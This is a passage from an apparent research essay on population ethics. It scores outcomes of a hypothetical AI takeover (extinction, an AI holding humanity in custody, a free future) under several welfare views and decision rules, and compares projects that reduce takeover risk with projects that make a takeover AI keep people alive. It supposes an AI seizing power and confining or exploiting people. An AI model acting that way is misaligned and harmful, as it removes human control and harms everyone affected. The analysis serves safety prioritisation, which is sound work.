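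Judging the utopia better than a 0.1% chance of something greater requires only that the utopia have at least a thousandth of the maximum value, so b could be about 4,000 times larger again.

To set b near 10^11, a defender has to judge, similarly, that keeping ten million people in custody for a guaranteed million years is about as good as a 50% chance of any future, however good, and a 50% chance of extinction. That is much harder to believe than the judgement about common-sense utopia, which has ten thousand times as many people alive at a time and owes much of its appeal to their freedom.

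## Choosing under risk between custody, extinction and freedom

People trying to influence how AI turns out can rarely guarantee an outcome, but they may be able to shift probability from one outcome to another. The value of a shift to or from custody depends on custody's score, s, on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the large free future scores 1. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody is worth s times as much as moving it from extinction to the free future, and moving it from custody to the free future is worth 1 − s times as much.

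Such values can be added and compared because the scale is based on gambles, so equal steps along it are equally valuable. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's version of the scale, going from 10% to 20% is as good as going from 45% to 55%.

| Custody's score | A view that gives this score | One point from extinction to custody | One point from custody to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average over later lives only, with an empty future at 0 | 1 | 0 |
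| 0.5 | Average over all human lives | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | V1 with a saturation scale of 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10^-6 | Total view | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| −0.1 | Average over all human lives, with custody at welfare 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

In the last row, getting an AI to keep people in custody rather than let them die out does harm, and freeing people from custody is worth more than preventing extinction.

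Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20%, and that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, as Greenblatt guessed, and the rest in custody. Let extinction score 0, freedom 1 and custody s. One project would cut the chance of a takeover to 19%. Another would ensure that any AI that took over kept people alive, which would move five percentage points from extinction to custody. The first project is worth 1 − 0.75s and the second 5s, so the second is better if s is more than about 0.17. If s is 0.5, the second project is worth four times as much as the first. If s is 0.01, it is worth about a twentieth as much.

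A project that makes custody more likely might also make freedom slightly less likely, for instance if people worried less about a takeover they expected to survive. If custody scores 0.5, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody offsets moving one point from freedom to custody. On the total view, moving all hundred points from extinction to custody would offset the loss of at most a ten-thousandth of a point of freedom.

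### Expected value and the average view

These comparisons assume that people should rank gambles by expected value. That assumption has stronger support under critical-level views, including the total view, than under the average view.

Suppose an AI could keep either or both of two groups, each with 10^11 people at welfare 2. Under one plan, a coin toss determines whether it keeps both groups or neither. Under the other, the toss determines which group it keeps. Every possible person has a 50% chance of living at welfare 2 under either plan. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) use a principle called Personal Good, which implies that these plans are equally good because they offer each person the same prospects. The plans also have equal expected value on a critical-level view, since both add 10^11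 lives at welfare 2 in expectation.

Expected averaging, which ranks gambles by their expected mean welfare, ranks the second plan higher. With 10^11 past people at welfare 1, the mean is 1.67 if both groups are kept and 1 if neither is, so the first plan has an expected mean of 1.33. The second plan has a mean of 1.5 however the coin lands.

Expected averaging's preference for the second plan depends on how well past people lived. If they had lived at welfare 3, the first plan would have an expected mean of 2.67 and the second a mean of 2.5, so expected averaging would favour the plan that risks extinction. A defender could still reply that the second plan is better because it guarantees that humanity survives, but that is not why expected averaging prefers it.

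Lederman and colleagues prove that a ranking of gambles must be an expected critical-level or critical-range view if it satisfies Personal Good, some basic conditions and most of the usual axioms of expected utility theory. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives a related family of views without assuming expected utility theory. *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population* (2021) gives three more derivations of additive views.

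For the average view, Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that there is "less to go on". They use expected averaging because it is a natural default and no alternative is widely accepted. They also argue that if a difference in means measures how much better one outcome is than another, multiplying it by a probability should at least roughly measure the value of that chance of getting the better outcome.

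Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, raise a more serious problem. Ann will live at welfare 1 if a coin lands heads and will never exist if it lands tails, whatever anyone chooses. Bob exists either way. One option gives him 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the other gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second is clearly better for Bob and makes no difference to Ann. But expected averaging ranks the first higher, by 4 to 3, because Bob's welfare counts fully toward the average when he exists alone and only half when Ann exists too.

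The same thing can happen with custody. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the 10^11 people in custody ever live, and eight billion people alive now can receive a benefit in only one of the two cases. They can have one extra unit of welfare each if humanity dies out after them, or 1.5 units each if custody follows. Since the odds are equal, the larger benefit is better for all of them, and it affects nobody else. But the smaller benefit would raise the mean by 0.08 if they receive it, and the larger by only 0.06, so expected averaging favours the smaller. V1 does too if its saturation scale is below 10^11. Gustafsson and Spears note that their objection also applies to variable-value views, but not to the total view or other additive views.

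### Dividing expected welfare by expected population

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) describe the rule that Tarsney considered as a reply to the argument from solipsism:

value of a gamble = expected total welfare / expected number of people

This rule agrees with the average view when the outcome is certain, and it avoids both of the problems above. It gives the AI's two plans the same value, 1.5, and favours the larger benefit in the other two cases. But under this rule, custody no longer scores better than it does on the total view.

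Let p be the chance of freedom in a gamble that otherwise ends in extinction. Under expected averaging, the gamble is as good as certain custody when:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1.999999 = 1.5, so p ≈ 0.5

Under the rival rule, it is as good when:

(10^11 + 2 × 10^17 × p) / (10^11 + 10^17 × p) = 1.5

Multiplying out gives 10^11 + 2 × 10^17 × p = 1.5 × 10^11 + 1.5 × 10^17 × p, so p is one in a million.

The results differ because expected averaging calculates the mean in each outcome before applying the probabilities. The size of the free future then hardly matters, since its mean cannot exceed 2. The rival rule applies the probabilities to the numbers of people first, so a one-in-a-million chance of 10^17 lives counts as 10^11 lives, exactly as many as custody adds. If all later lives are at welfare 2 and their expected number is N, the rule gives a value of 2 − 10^11/(10^11 + N). This value increases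 with N, so the rule ranks every gamble among the three outcomes as the total view does.

McCarthy and colleagues also consider a rule that takes each possible person's expected welfare, assuming that person exists, and averages it over everyone who might exist. The table compares the four rules, first in a small example from McCarthy and colleagues with numbers filled in, and then for custody.

| Rule | Value of an even chance of one person at 0 or two people at 12 | Chance of freedom as good as certain custody |
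|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 12 | 10^-6 |
| Expected mean welfare | 6 | 0.5 |
| Expected total divided by expected number | 8 | 10^-6 |
| Average of possible people's expectations | 9 | none, because any chance is better |

The last rule ignores how likely people are to exist. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of freedom makes 10^17 people possible, each with welfare 2, so under this rule the gamble is worth almost 2 and certain custody is worth 1.5. Gustafsson and Spears show that the rule can also rank one option above another that has a higher mean however things turn out.

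McCarthy and colleagues consider the rival rule better behaved than the other two ways of averaging, but it violates the independence condition that relative scores depend on. Suppose people in custody live at welfare 1.5. Under the rule, certain custody has a value of 1.25, which is higher than extinction's value of 1. If each is instead combined with a 50% chance of freedom, the gamble with extinction has a value of 1.999998 and the gamble with custody 1.9999975, so the ranking reverses. This happens because the chance of freedom raises expected welfare per expected person almost to 2, and adding people at 1.5 lowers it.

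The same reversal occurs whenever the chance of freedom is above one in a million. Someone who follows the rule and thinks freedom is at all likely should hope that, if humanity loses control, it dies out instead of living in custody at 1.5. That is hard to accept when the same person ranks this custody above extinction. A defender of the average view must either accept this result or use a rule that can oppose the interests of everyone affected, and only that rule gives custody a score of a half.

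### Advice when custody and extinction are incomparable

If the critical range runs from 0 to 1.5, custody at welfare 1 is incomparable with extinction, but the view can still rank many gambles that involve these two outcomes. Under the rule that Lederman and colleagues study, one gamble is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every critical level in the range.

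Custody at welfare 1 scores 5 × 10^-7 when the critical level is 0 and -10^-6 when it is 1.5. Certain custody is therefore worse than any gamble that gives more than a one-in-two-million chance of freedom at welfare 2 and extinction otherwise. At every critical level, shifting a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of probability from extinction to freedom is better than shifting ten percentage points from extinction to custody. So for most choices made before a takeover, the best option on this view is the one that most increases the chance of freedom, and the comparison between custody and extinction hardly matters.

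The incomparability of custody and extinction matters when freedom is no longer possible, or when neither option affects its probability. People can then choose either option without choosing the worse one. Small improvements to custody do not change this, since custody at 1.1 is also incomparable with extinction.

This permissiveness can lead people to a worse outcome over several choices. Suppose the AI offers to keep later generations at welfare 1.1, and people refuse because extinction is no worse. If it then offers to keep the same number at welfare 1, they may accept because custody is no worse than extinction. Neither choice was a mistake by itself, but the result is worse than the first offer at every critical level. People could avoid this by deciding in advance never to accept less than they have refused, but an offer no longer available would then restrict their choices.

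Lederman and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty using Negative Dominance, an axiom Lederman introduced in 2023. It holds that one gamble cannot be better than another if none of its outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's. The difficulty arises in the earlier example of the AI with two groups if people live at welfare 1.01 under the first plan, which keeps both groups or neither, and at 1 under the second, which keeps exactly one. The first plan is better at every critical level, because it adds the same expected number of lives at slightly higher welfare. But having both groups at 1.01 is incomparable with having one group at 1, and so is having no group. A critical-range view therefore ranks the first plan higher even though neither of its outcomes is at least as good as the second plan's outcome, which violates Negative Dominance.

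Lederman and colleagues prove that adding Negative Dominance to their other conditions leaves only views with a single critical level. Someone who wants to keep a range of critical levels can reject Negative Dominance by arguing that the first plan is better wherever the critical level lies. This reply works best if the range represents uncertainty or vagueness about a single critical level. It is less convincing for someone who thinks that outcomes within the range really are incomparable.

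A wider range leaves more options unranked. McCarthy and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two gambles are comparable only if they have the same expected population. Guaranteed custody could then be compared with a gamble on freedom only if the chance of freedom were exactly one in a million, and even guaranteed freedom could not be ranked above extinction.

### When custody might turn out good or bad

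The calculations so far treat the number of people in custody and their welfare as known. If both are uncertain, the value of custody has to be worked out for each possible case and weighted by that case's probability. The expected number of people and their expected welfare are not enough to calculate it.

Uncertainty about the number of lives can by itself lower custody's score on the average view. Suppose that custody at welfare 2 is equally likely to last a thousand years or two million years. The expected number of lives is about 10^11, as in the main example, so custody still scores one in a million on the total view. On the average view, the shorter custody scores 0.001 and the longer one 0.67, so the expected score is about 0.33 instead of 0.5. Extra lives raise the mean by less and less, so the chance of a longer custody does not make up for the chance of a shorter one.

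Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI keeps 10^11 people at welfare 2, and a 20% chance that it keeps 10^12 people at −1, perhaps because it wants human labour. The expected number of people is 2.8 × 10^11, and welfare averages 1.4 across the two cases when weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying these gives a large positive figure. But the bad case contains ten times as many people, so the expected total is negative:

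0.8 × (2 × 10^11) − 0.2 × 10^12 = −4 × 10^10

The table gives custody's expected score and the highest chance of the bad case at which custody is still at least as good as extinction.

| View | Expected score with a 20% chance of the bad case | Highest acceptable chance of the bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −2 × 10^-7 | 17% |
| Critical level of 1.5 | −9 × 10^-6 | 2% |
| Average over all human lives | 0.04 | 22% |
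| V1 over all human lives, with a saturation scale of 10^11 | 0.10 | 29% |

The average view and V1 allow more risk because they give each life less weight when there are many, whether the lives are good or bad. Keeping 10^12 people at welfare −1 instead of 10^11 makes the loss ten times as large on the total view, but less than twice as large on the average view. With a critical range from 0 to 1.5, custody is better than extinction if the chance of the bad case is below 2%, worse if it is above 17%, and incomparable in between. Under the rival rule for averages, the limit is about 5%.

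Improving how an AI would treat people can therefore matter more than making it keep them. On the average view, replacing extinction with this uncertain custody is worth only 0.04, but halving the chance of the bad case, to 10%, would raise the score to 0.27. On the total view, the same change would make custody better than extinction, with a score of 4 × 10^-7. With a critical level of 1.5, custody would still be worse than extinction.
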